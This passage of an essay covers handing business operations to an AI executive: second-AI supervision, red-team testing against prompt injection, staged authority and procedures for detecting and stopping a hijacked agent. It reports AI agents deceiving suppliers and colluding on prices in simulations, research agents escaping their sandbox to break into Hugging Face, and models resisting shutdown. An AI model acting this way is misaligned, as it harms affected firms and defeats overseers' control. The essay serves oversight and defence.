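A second AI is an attractive supervisor because it works all night and costs little. Anthropic tried this in phase two of Project Vend, when it put an agent called Seymour Cash in charge of Claudius, the agent running a shop in Anthropic's offices. Seymour set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius reported to it in a shared chat channel. Seymour also announced that it had to approve all financial decisions and that no price could leave a margin below 50%.

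After Seymour's arrival, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Meanwhile, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up all of the revenue from a sale rather than part of it, as a discount does.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove bad judgement, because Claudius may have asked mostly for reasonable things. The refunds and credits are stronger evidence. The supervisor restricted one way of giving money away, and concessions shifted to other forms. This resembles payment splitting, although nobody planned it. The example company should therefore set one cap on all concessions to customers, including discounts, refunds, credits and free goods.

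The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of the shop's weekly results, with heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. But Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Seymour. Over the same period, Anthropic also switched to newer models, added tools and opened more shops, and its staff began to tire of asking for deals. Without a comparison shop, nobody can separate these causes.

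Anthropic gives more credit to required procedures. Claudius had to research the price and delivery time of a new product before making an offer, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. It could see what each item had cost and collect a customer's money before ordering. A separate agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise, leaving Claudius to sell food and drinks. Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay online, so that it would always have to check with a person before buying.

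Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. They sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Both approved the illegal onion contract, and Seymour later accepted the forged board minutes at The Wall Street Journal.

### When two checkers miss the same thing

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. Suppose two checkers each miss a fraction *p* of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same request with probability *p*². If their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the probability is:

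**p² + ρp(1 − p)**

The correlation ρ is 0 if the two checkers' mistakes are independent and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each checker's result has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The second term is the covariance, which is how much shared mistakes raise the chance that both checkers miss.

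Suppose each checker misses 10% of bad requests.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that both miss | Bad requests approved out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker also approves 55 of the 100 bad requests that the first approved, when a director might have expected 10. A weaker checker that fails for different reasons would do better. If it missed 30% of bad requests but its mistakes were independent of the first checker's, it would approve only 30 of those 100, and both checkers would miss 3% of all bad requests.

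Nobody has measured ρ for Seymour and Claudius. Using a different developer's model should lower it, but perhaps not by much, because the best attack emails in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment usually fooled other developers' models too. An attacker could also send only requests that he knows will fool both models, and then the average correlation over ordinary requests would be of little use to the company.

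A second checker also refuses some legitimate requests. If both checkers must approve and each independently refuses 5% of legitimate requests, the company turns down almost 10% of them.

The example company could still use a second AI to look for mistakes, as long as its agreement doesn't allow a higher limit. The second AI should see the original invoice and purchase order without the first one's explanation, and answer a narrow question, such as whether the goods on the two documents match. A fixed rule in the harness is still a better second check wherever the company can write one, because persuasive wording in an email has no effect on it.

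### The limits of human approval

A person has different weaknesses from a language model, so human approval should reduce common-cause failure, but this depends on what the person sees. If the finance manager reads only the AI executive's summary of an invoice, she will tend to approve its errors. Her mistakes will then correlate with the AI's, and the formula will apply to her as it does to Seymour.

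People can also trust a machine's advice over what they see. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, published in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of the images when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

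A wrong account number on an invoice is easier to check than a faint shadow on a mammogram. But the radiologists had specialist training and the full image, while a busy finance manager approving a payment may have only a few lines of text and a button. The experiment also suggests that a run of correct advice leaves people poorly prepared for the first wrong advice. A manager who has received 500 sensible requests from an AI executive is in the same position.

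The explanation that comes with a request can make this worse. OWASP's (2025) list of agent risks includes cases where confident, polished explanations misled people into approving harmful actions, though it doesn't show how often this happens. The approval screen should therefore show the original invoice, the purchase order and the account on file, and ordinary software should mark any differences. The AI executive's reasons can appear after the approver has made a first decision.

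Giving an approver fewer requests is clearly better, but she may still get into the habit of saying yes. Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad. If she handles 100 a day, she has under five minutes for each and sees a bad one about every ten working days. If the authority table reduces the load to five a day, she can spend ten minutes on each, but she sees a bad one only every 200 working days, or less than twice a year.

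The company can counter the habit by having the harness add one false request to her queue each week and cancel it if she approves it. This keeps her alert and measures how well the check works. If she misses 5 of 52 in a year, her true miss rate is probably between 3% and 21%. That range is wide, but most companies have no figure at all. She should know that the tests exist and that she won't lose her job over a miss. Otherwise, she may protect herself by refusing everything.

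Some actions should require approval from two people. The example company could require two directors to approve any payment above $100,000, and have the bank enforce the rule. Each director should decide before learning what the other decided, because a director who sees a colleague's signature may assume the colleague checked the request. A request that nobody answers should expire. An attacker could also keep sending requests until an approver gives in.

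### How official guidance compares

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the six agencies' joint guidance on 1 May 2026. The guidance supports most of the measures described here, including least privilege, limits that agents can't override and human approval before high-impact actions. It leaves each organisation to set the amounts and waiting times.

The agencies are stricter than the authority table in one respect, because they advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. An AI executive in control of payments, pay and contracts goes against that advice. The table brings the example company closer to following it, since most of what the AI still does alone is routine. But payroll data is sensitive however small the payment, and a board that keeps the AI executive in charge of it should record that it is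 departing from the guidance and why.

The agencies also recommend that several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and that a person also approve high-risk ones. The common-cause calculation is a reason for caution about relying on several agents, because agents that share a model may make the same mistake. The agencies warn in the same document that one compromised agent can exploit trust and consensus among the others. For moderate risks, delaying actions so that a person can review the queue is probably safer than a vote among copies of one model.

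OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for an AI system's ability to do more than it should. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, it ranks third in the 2026 list, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. It was sixth in 2025. In a comment published by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk on which expert opinion and incident records agree most clearly. He advised companies to set limits, before an agent acts, on what it can reach if it is fooled. Zenity supports the project and has a commercial interest in agent security, but his advice is consistent with the exposure calculation.

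OWASP's list for agents adds a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. It goes further than least privilege, which limits what the AI executive can access, by also limiting what it may do with that access without asking. The example company's AI executive needs access to supplier contracts to draft a renewal, but it does not need the authority to sign one.

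The US standards agency NIST has published less guidance so far. Its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is adapting the agency's general security controls to AI, with separate versions planned for single agents and groups of agents. When NIST last updated the project's page, on 20 October 2026, only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI were available. Neither is a finished set of controls for agents, so a company that needs a checklist now will have to start from the other guidance. NIST is also working on how agents prove their identity and authority, and its February 2026 paper on that subject drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

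The healthcare company in Maiti's *Caging the Agents* uses some of these safeguards. Besides the credential proxy and the network rules, his design isolates each agent from the rest of its machine. A fourth layer uses labels and instructions to tell the model which text to trust. Maiti calls this layer the most brittle because it depends on the model's compliance. The example company keeps its payment limits out of the AI executive's instructions for the same reason.

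The design limits where an agent can connect but does not sort actions by size or by whether they can be reversed. Its main provision for human approval is an instruction telling the agent to ask a person when in doubt. That leaves the agent to decide when it needs approval, which the six agencies advise against. The instruction would also fail against a forgery good enough to fool the agent, because the agent would have no doubt and so would not ask.

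Maiti's evidence is weaker than his summary suggests. He reports a 90-day deployment, but the three versions of the system he dates span about five weeks, from 3 February to 9 March 2026, and the full four-layer design was still planned for a later move. He claims that this design directly addresses nine of the eleven cases in the study by Shapira and colleagues, but he matched each case to a defence on paper and did not repeat the attacks against the finished system.

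## Testing it before handing over control

Matching each attack to a defence on paper, as Maiti did, doesn't show that the defence works. The example company can test its defences in five stages: a replay of past decisions, a shadow run in which the AI executive decides but cannot act, an attack by a red team (people asked to attack a system to find its weaknesses), a trial with small sums, and a gradual increase in the AI's authority. The stages that put no money at risk come first, so that most faults appear while they are cheap to fix.

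*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on software that learns by trial and error, gives a similar order for systems that control computer networks. It puts stress tests before the replay, and it allows full deployment only after the operators have tested their monitoring and their ability to switch back to the old system. At the example company, the old system is its staff, so the board should keep the purchasing clerk until the last stage ends.

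### Replaying past decisions

In a replay, the AI executive receives the records of an old decision as they stood that day and makes the decision itself. A company might replay 500 invoices from the last year in which people ran purchasing. The tester must remove anything written later, such as a note that a supplier turned out to be dishonest, or the AI's judgment will look better than it is. The finance manager then judges each disagreement without knowing which decision was the AI's, because the old decision may have been the mistake.

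A replay takes a few days and can reveal that the AI misreads invoices or doesn't know a company rule. It can't show how other people would have responded to different decisions. If the AI would have ordered twice as many cartons in March, the April stock records no longer apply.

Replays are also a weak test of how the AI handles rare events. If the year included only three frauds, a system that misses 63% of frauds would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of catching all three. The company should stop if the AI pays an invoice that staff had rightly refused, or keeps breaking a written rule after someone has corrected its instructions.

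### A shadow run

During a shadow run, the AI executive reads the company's real messages as they arrive and decides what to do, while people continue to run the business. The test harness swaps every tool that can take an action for a recorder, so a call to the payment tool creates a log entry but doesn't send a payment.

The recorder has to return some answer to the model. If it reports that the payment went through, the AI's notes will gradually diverge from what the staff did, so the harness should reload the true records every night. Even tools that only look things up can leak data. EchoLeak sent data out through the web address of an image, and an AI in a shadow run could leak the customer list in the same way unless the harness blocks its outgoing connections.

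A two-month trial would cover two payrolls and, at 30 invoices a day, about 1,200 payment decisions. That is long enough to reveal lost instructions, growing backlogs and trouble with unusual requests. If the finance manager judges a sample of decisions by the staff and the AI without knowing who made each one, the company can also estimate error rates for its staff as well as the AI.

A shadow run can't show the effects of the AI's own actions, such as how a supplier replies to its offer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also warn that an AI may behave differently when it isn't being tested. Using real mail makes a shadow run harder for the AI to recognise, but it could still detect one if a payment it ordered never appears in any bank statement.

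If the AI proposes even one payment to a wrong account, the test should stop. After the repair, the count of correct decisions restarts from zero, because the system that made the earlier ones has changed.

### How little a clean result proves

Surgeons have a similar problem when an operation has caused no serious complications so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind them of a simple formula, often called the rule of three. As with repeated attacks, *n* independent trials with a failure rate of *p* all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

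**upper 95% bound ≈ 3 ÷ *n***

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation works for more than about 30 trials.

If the AI executive resists 300 hostile messages without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At 1,000 hostile messages a month, that would mean about 10 successful attacks. The company would need 3,000 tests without a failure to lower that maximum to about one a month. A single failure in 300 tests would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

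The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and the true rate is probably lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds, for example by multiplying the bounds for two safeguards, makes the result even more pessimistic. A board should use the bound to judge how much risk a test has ruled out, not to forecast losses.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, and it can be too optimistic if they aren't. Suppose a tester writes ten false invoices and makes 30 versions of each by changing the names and amounts. If all 30 versions of an invoice succeed or fail together, the company has effectively run ten tests, and the upper bound is 26%.

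### Attackers who change their methods

Even 300 independent tests measure resistance only to the kind of attack the tester chose. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, a fixed attack failed in every scenario that human contestants beat. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) attributes such gaps partly to defences that judge whether text looks suspicious, when they should check whether the action fits the user's task.

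*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that tried to extract secrets from language models, revising its methods over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine sets of defences. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. Ordinary software that checked each reply before releasing it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Software can recognise a planted secret more easily than it can judge a contract, so the result supports fixed checks mainly where the company can state exactly what to block.

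A long contest better shows what persistent attackers can achieve. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. The number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the contestants had not run out of ideas when the contest ended.

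If each attack has a 0.5% chance of success, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 22% of the time, so a company could run a test with no successful attacks on a model that skilled people had fooled many times. The contestants had an advantage over most real attackers, because they could read the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for.

A failed attack can also mean that the attacker was weak. *RAISED* (2026) tested its own defence with an attacking program, but the program got no signal about which attempts came closer to working, so the paper does not count the failed attacks as evidence of robustness. A red team should therefore first show that it can fool an unprotected copy of the system, because otherwise its failure against the protected one means little.

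### A two-week exercise for the example company

The company could hire two outside testers for two weeks and invite warehouse staff to join in. They would try to move money to an account they control, change a limit or a supplier record, obtain the payroll file, and make the system lose or repeat work. In the first week, the testers would know only what a stranger could find. In the second, they would also have the AI's instructions and the authority table, since a former employee or a thief with a stolen password might have both.

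They attack a copy that uses the same model version, instructions and limits as the real system, but has invented suppliers and employees and a test bank account. The rules forbid contact with real customers or suppliers. The company obtains written permission from the firms that supply the model and host the harness, and any director can halt the exercise. The finance manager handles approvals as usual. She knows an exercise is under way but not which requests are false. Even a $2,000 prize would give the warehouse staff a reason to keep trying. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe offered $40,000.

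| Test | What the red team does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Forged order | Sends 50 false orders by email, chat and phone, including unsigned resolutions and expired ones, mixed with 20 valid orders | No false order changes a setting, and all 20 valid orders take effect |
| False invoice | Sends 300 false invoices of many kinds, revising them after each failure, mixed with 200 honest ones | No money reaches a false account, no supplier record changes without a phone call, and the company pays at least 190 honest invoices on time |
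| Overload | Sends 400 requests in an hour, including ten urgent ones and five false invoices | No request disappears, a person sees each urgent one within 30 minutes, and every payment limit still holds |
| Supplier outage | Cuts the connection to the model after 23 of the 40 wages in a test payroll | Each employee gets paid exactly once, and staff finish by the usual deadline |

The supplier outage is a form of chaos testing, or breaking parts of a system on purpose to see how well the rest keeps working. The six agencies recommend it for AI agents. The testers should also combine the tests, for example by sending a forged order during the overload, when staff have the least time to check it.

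Testers should count failures of the model separately from failures of the safeguards around it. If a false invoice fools the model but the harness blocks the payment, the safeguard has worked, and the company has learned how much it depends on that safeguard. A forged order that gets past the signature check is more serious. The check is ordinary software that should give the same answer every time, so a single failure means it has a defect, and the process should stop until someone fixes the defect.

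Testers should judge each result by the bank and supplier records, not by what the AI executive reports. In the contest, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and leave no trace in the agent's final reply, and contestants did this thousands of times.

When an agent fails a test, the testers need to know whether the failure was an isolated mistake. In *AI Agents Are Learning to Skirt the Rules*, Glinska reports that Gavin Aydelotte, whose company SnowCrash Labs sells such tests, suggests repeating the task under the same pressure with different details. He expects goal-directed behaviour to persist, unlike an isolated mistake. But an instruction lost from the context window can also cause the same error every time, so repetition alone doesn't show the cause. Aydelotte's next step is more informative, as the testers block the easiest route and see whether the agent stops or looks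 for a way around.

The red team can find weaknesses that nobody at the company imagined, but it can't prove that none remain. Criminals can spend more than two weeks on an attack, and they may know methods that the testers don't.

### Small sums and wider authority

After the company has fixed the problems the red team found, the AI executive can begin to spend real money. For the first month, it might have an account with $5,000 and make payments of up to $500 to suppliers already on file. This reveals problems that a test copy can't reproduce, such as a bank that rejects a payment format or a supplier who ignores emails from software. Because the sums are small, the trial doesn't show what a thief would attempt for $2 million. The company should end the trial if the AI pays the wrong payee, makes a double payment or takes any action outside the authority table.

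A small budget limits the loss only if the AI can't commit the company to spending more. Luna, the AI store manager, had $100,000 to spend, but the rent for its shop totals $270,000 over the whole lease, based on the monthly rate in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Andon Labs signed the lease itself, and the example company should likewise not let its AI sign contracts during an early trial.

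The company should also record every time a person has to help the system. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs helped Luna with permits. Andon Labs also had to remind Luna of its own handbook before it acted on the employee who was late. Without a record of such help, a board could mistake the staff's work for the AI's.

The rule of three can show how fast to raise the payment limit. Suppose the AI makes 200 payments in the first month without an error. The upper bound on its error rate is 1.5%, or three wrong payments a month. With a $500 limit, they would cost at most $1,500. If the board raised the limit to $5,000, the possible loss would rise to $15,000 a month. To keep it at $1,500, the company would need 2,000 clean payments before the increase, which would take ten months at the same pace.

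Reaching $20,000 this way would take 8,000 clean payments, or more than three years. Few boards will wait that long, so for larger sums the company has to rely on the harness, the bank's limits and human approval instead of the AI's record. An AI that handles small payments well may also still mishandle large ones. The calculation leaves out attackers, who may wait until the limit is high enough to justify an attack.

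The six agencies recommend increasing an agent's independence gradually and withdrawing it when failures occur. The example company should widen one power at a time, so that it can tell which change caused a problem. Longer use will reveal seasonal problems and how staff react to the AI's decisions. After a serious error, the affected power should automatically return to its previous limit, and raising it again should require the directors' signatures.

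### When the model or a tool changes

These results apply only to the combination of model, instructions and tools that was tested. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes a simulated vending-machine business in which Andon Labs tests different models. Claude models lied to suppliers, invented competitors' quotes and fixed prices with rival agents far more often than other leading models. GPT-5.5 did almost none of this and won its round by charging less. If the example company switched models to save money, its AI could start breaking competition law even though nobody had changed its instructions.

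A new version from the same developer can also behave differently. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, Claude Opus 4.6 colluded and deceived in the simulation. Anthropic used the findings to adjust its training, and Opus 4.8 deceived less. This change was an improvement, but a customer would have had to repeat the tests to detect it.

Repeating only the old attacks can make a new version look safer than it is, because the developer may have trained it on them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a model trained on attacks that worked against earlier versions may still fail against unfamiliar ones, even in the same situation. The red team therefore needs to write new attacks for each version and keep the old ones as a minimum check.

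The system needs new tests whenever it gains a tool, even if the model stays the same. Ten tools can form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. Any of the new pairs might be as dangerous as the combination of editing a supplier record and paying an invoice. The tester can concentrate on pairs that connect outside text to money, secrets or limits. Aydelotte recommends rerunning tests regularly and after known changes, with a full new round when the AI is given wider authority. He profits from that advice, but it is hard to see how a test of last year's system could justify the current limits.

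Until the new version passes, the company can keep the old one running or go back to using the AI only for advice. A replay and a week in shadow mode may be enough for a small wording change in the instructions. A new model should go through every stage again, though the trial with small sums can be shorter if no problems turn up in the earlier stages.

### Whether to delegate at all

Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told a business conference in June 2026 that he doubted humans could do much better than AI at running a vending machine. He advised large companies to build a "shadow copy" of themselves and let an AI run it alongside the real company to see where the AI fails. Lichtenberg reports Petersson's rough estimate that AI is zero years away from running vending machines, two from running a company like Walmart and five from running health care businesses.

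Some of Petersson's evidence is good. Models passed the human benchmark in Andon Labs' simulation in May 2025, and by late that year the real machine in Anthropic's office made a profit. His firm's café in Stockholm also passed a Swedish labour inspection, though such inspections don't test resistance to fraud. But Petersson offered no comparison with a person running the same machine, and the firm's shop and café both lost money at first.

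Andon Labs earns most of its money by testing models for AI developers, so it has an incentive to find faults, and it has published many of its own faults. Since September 2026 it has also offered Pion, a platform where other people can run companies with AI agents, so it now also benefits when they delegate work to AI. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage".

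IT Security Guru published *Could AI Replace the CEO?* in March 2026, after reports that Mark Zuckerberg was building an AI agent to help him run Meta. In it, three security practitioners argued for keeping humans in charge. Dray Agha of Huntress wants AI to advise a human executive who remains accountable for risk and security. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point fears that leaders who always depend on AI will lose the skills to run a company when its systems fail. Matt Conlon of Cytidel thinks that companies without human leaders would repeat the same plans and lose their originality.

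All three work for security vendors, which benefit when executives worry about AI. But their advice isn't obviously self-serving, because an AI that only advises leaves less to protect than one with a bank credential. They offered arguments without measurements. Wilson's argument is the easiest to test, since the outage exercise shows whether staff can still finish a payroll by hand. Agha's point about accountability isn't decisive, because a company remains responsible for what its AI does whether or not a person made the decision. Accountability does require a named person with the authority to overrule the AI.

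The main disagreement is over whether human review catches enough errors to justify the delay. The example company can measure this with the false requests it adds to the finance manager's queue. If she approves most of them, her review is close to the mirage that Andon Labs describes, and keeping the AI as an adviser will gain the company little until it has a better check. If she catches nearly all of them, the company would lose a working safeguard by removing her review.

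Delegating a task to the AI is justified when the AI makes serious errors no more often than staff do in a fair comparison, limits outside the model keep any loss affordable, and people can take over the work. Small payments that match a purchase order could meet these conditions within months. The AI should remain an adviser when one mistake could ruin the company or when the result depends on claims nobody can check. This includes signing supply contracts, because one signature could commit the company to $3.6 million, and no series of $500 payments can show that the AI would refuse a bad contract.

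## Detecting a takeover, stopping the system and carrying on without it

Limits and tests make a takeover rarer and less damaging, but they can't rule one out, so the directors need a way to notice when someone else is controlling their AI executive. Most of what they know about the company comes from the executive's own reports, and an attacker who controls the executive also controls those reports.

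### Why its own reports don't reveal a takeover

Suppose a thief has controlled the example company's AI executive for a month, and every Friday it pays him $3,000 for packaging that never arrives. The Monday report lists the payment under packaging. A director who asks about it gets a plausible answer, a purchase order and an invoice, because the AI executive also raised the order, filed the invoice and wrote the answer.

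A reassuring report from an AI executive is almost no evidence that it hasn't been hijacked. Suppose the directors put the chance of a takeover at 1%. An honest executive reports that all is well in 95 weeks out of 100, and a hijacked one does so every week. After one more good report, the chance of a takeover is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95), or 1.05%, slightly higher than before. If an outside bookkeeper checks the accounts instead, and her check misses 20% of takeovers and raises a false query in 5% of honest weeks, finding nothing lowers the chance from 1% to 0.21%.

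### Signals from outside the system

Her check works only if her information comes from sources other than the AI executive. The bank should send her its statements directly, and the warehouse should send her its signed delivery notes, so that she can look for payments without a delivery. Automatically comparing the harness's log with the bank's records can't replace her check, because a payment that a hijacked executive makes itself appears in both.

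The second signal is the harness's log, as long as it is copied to storage that the AI executive can't alter. A gap in the log should also raise an alarm. If the harness normally writes an entry every minute, ten minutes without one means that the harness has failed or somebody has disconnected the log.

The third consists of alerts on changes to payees, limits, instructions and administrator accounts. A firm of 40 people makes perhaps a few such changes a month, so two people can read every alert. The alerts should go to their phones through a service that the AI executive doesn't use, because an executive with access to the company's email could delete alerts sent there.

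Staff also need a way to reach the board directly. A packer may know that no packaging came on Friday, but if he can only message the AI executive, the thief can answer him. The company can post two directors' phone numbers in the warehouse and promise that nobody will lose shifts for calling. It should print the same numbers on its purchase orders, since an unpaid supplier or a company under attack may notice the problem first.

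### How OpenAI learned what its agents had done

During internal tests in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were research models with some safeguards switched off, and no outsider had taken them over. The timeline is still useful because OpenAI, which has far more security staff than any mail-order firm, took days to learn what its own systems were doing.

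There are two main accounts. The first is a Reuters article that relied mostly on unnamed sources, which The Straits Times ran as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that the account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when asked what they were. The second is OpenAI's own technical report, published in August.

| July 2026 | OpenAI's report | Reuters' account |
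|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | Agents reach the public internet on 8 July | An agent tries to leave its test environment around 9 July |
| 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | The same dates, from Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The same |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | No contact mentioned |
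| 18–19 | An alert on 19 July starts an investigation | Staff find clues in logs over the weekend, for reasons Reuters could not establish |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved | The companies discuss the hack for the first time, on or around this date |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The same |

The accounts agree that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and that OpenAI connected it with its own agents about a week after it ended. They differ most clearly on the first contact. Both versions could be true if Reuters' sources were describing the first conversation about OpenAI's role, since on 17 July OpenAI was asking as a possible victim. According to OpenAI's conference talk, the link emerged when OpenAI asked for stolen credentials to be revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline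 of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

OpenAI's report is more critical than Reuters was of the company's conduct in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. They took the system offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but the tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

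No outsider has fully checked the detection dates. OpenAI commissioned a review from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period ends before the alert of 19 July.

At the example company, someone outside the team that runs the AI executive should read each serious alert, because the people closest to a system tend to find innocent explanations for them. The company also needs a published contact address that the AI executive doesn't manage, so that an outside organization in Hugging Face's position can reach a person.

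### Stopping it, in order

The company should keep the steps below on paper, so that a director who suspects a takeover does not have to work out where to start. The steps deal with the fastest-spreading losses first.

1. **Freeze payments at the bank.** The finance manager phones the bank on a number from the company's own records and asks it to block all outgoing payments from the AI executive's account. Customers' money can still come in. She also asks the bank to recall any recent payment that looks wrong. The freeze comes first because it works even if the thief has his own copy of the credential or controls the harness.

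2. **Revoke credentials.** An administrator cancels each credential at the service that issued it, starting with those that can create others. He also ends open sessions, because a program that has already logged in may stay logged in after a password change. He then looks for accounts nobody remembers creating. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had made.

3. **Cut tool access.** The harness switches off every tool, every scheduled task and any further agents that the executive has created, and the machine loses its outside connections. If the executive has a robot body, someone presses its stop button. A list of every running copy helps here. OpenAI reported all work with the affected family of models shut down by 23 July, then found one more copy running on 29 July.

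4. **Preserve evidence.** Before anyone repairs or restarts anything, a second administrator copies the logs, memory, instructions and current context to storage that the first can't change. Wiping the machine may feel like the safe choice, but it destroys the only record of when the takeover began, which the company needs for its recovery.

5. **Tell staff whose orders now count.** A director does this in person or by phone, and names the people in charge of each area. Staff must ignore anything further from the AI executive, including a message that the problem is over.

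A company with enough people can take several of these steps at once. A director working alone at night should be able to take at least the first.

Typing "stop" to the AI executive is not on the list because it may not work. It only adds the word to the model's context window, and the model's next output may still be another payment. The attacker may have told the model to expect a false order to stop. The harness may not deliver the message until the current task ends, and a second copy of the agent may never receive it. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting her emails after she told it to stop, even though no attacker was involved. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have tried to resist being switched off, for instance by disabling the switch.

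A typed instruction to stop therefore works only if the model complies. Revoking access works even if it doesn't, because the bank's computer rejects a cancelled credential from the harness whatever the model has read or written. For the same reason, the pause that any single director can order should be a switch that makes the harness refuse every tool call. An attacker who controls the harness could remove that switch, so the company still needs the phone call to the bank.

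### When an attacker wants the stop

If a company's AI executive is easy to shut down, attackers can exploit that. A rival could set off a false alarm in the week before Christmas, or a blackmailer could repeatedly threaten to set one off. A thief could trigger a shutdown so that tired staff have to pay invoices by hand, without the harness's checks, and then phone the finance manager with an urgent, fraudulent bill.

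A director should order a stop if the chance of a takeover, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of the stop. If a full day's stop costs the example company $15,000 in overtime and late orders, and payments are capped at $100,000 a day, the director should stop everything when the chance of a takeover is above 15%. The cap also makes the company harder to paralyse, because under the original limits, with $2 million at risk, the threshold would be 0.75% and almost any odd event would justify a shutdown.

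Pausing only one of the AI's powers lowers the cost further. If a day without automatic payments costs $1,000, the director has enough reason to pause them when he or she sees even a 1% chance of a takeover. The AI can keep setting prices and ordering stock in the meantime. If the bank's records confirm the suspicion, the director can pause everything.

Outsiders shouldn't be able to trigger an automatic pause easily. If ten suspicious emails in an hour shut down purchasing, anyone with an email account can shut it down. The harness should pause in response to events that outsiders can't easily cause, such as a surge in payments actually sent, and should only raise an alert about suspicious emails.

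When a caller claiming to be a director demands a stop, the finance manager freezes payments at once and then checks the call by phoning the director back on the number in the register. Restarting the system is riskier than stopping it, because a thief wants it running again, so a restart should need three directors. If a spiteful director keeps halting the company, the others need two days to remove his key from the register, and the company has to be able to work without its AI executive for that long in any case.

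### Running the company by hand

Each of the AI executive's powers needs a named human deputy and a substitute for that deputy. At the example company, the finance manager takes over payments and payroll, the warehouse manager takes over stock, and a sales manager holds prices at the level a director last confirmed. Their logins must already exist and not depend on the AI executive. The finance manager can pay urgent bills from the account she uses to top up the executive's account.

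Without the AI, one clerk can handle thirty invoices a day in five hours, at ten minutes each. But if the company dismissed its purchasing clerk once the AI had proved reliable, it needs someone else who has stayed in practice.

The deputies also need records they can trust. The nightly copies with a separate provider meet most of this need. PocketOS kept its live data and backups in the same place, and one command deleted both. An offline backup, on a drive plugged in only while someone updates it, also protects against an attacker who gets into the provider's account. A printed sheet with the phone numbers of the bank, the suppliers and all 40 employees is also worth having, because the contact list may be in a system that the company has just switched off.

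### Restoring a clean version

The hardest part of the recovery is deciding which version of the executive's memory is clean. If the takeover began on 3 March and the company found it on 20 March, the copy from 19 March contains the thief's notes. The administrator has to find the earliest sign of the attack in the preserved logs and restore a copy from a few days before it, in case he missed an earlier sign. Staff can then add back the genuine later notes by hand. A company that keeps copies for only 30 days will have no clean one after a takeover that lasted six weeks, so it should also keep one copy from each month for a year.

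Replacing the machine is easier than cleaning it. The administrator builds a new one, loads the last instructions the directors signed, and issues new credentials.

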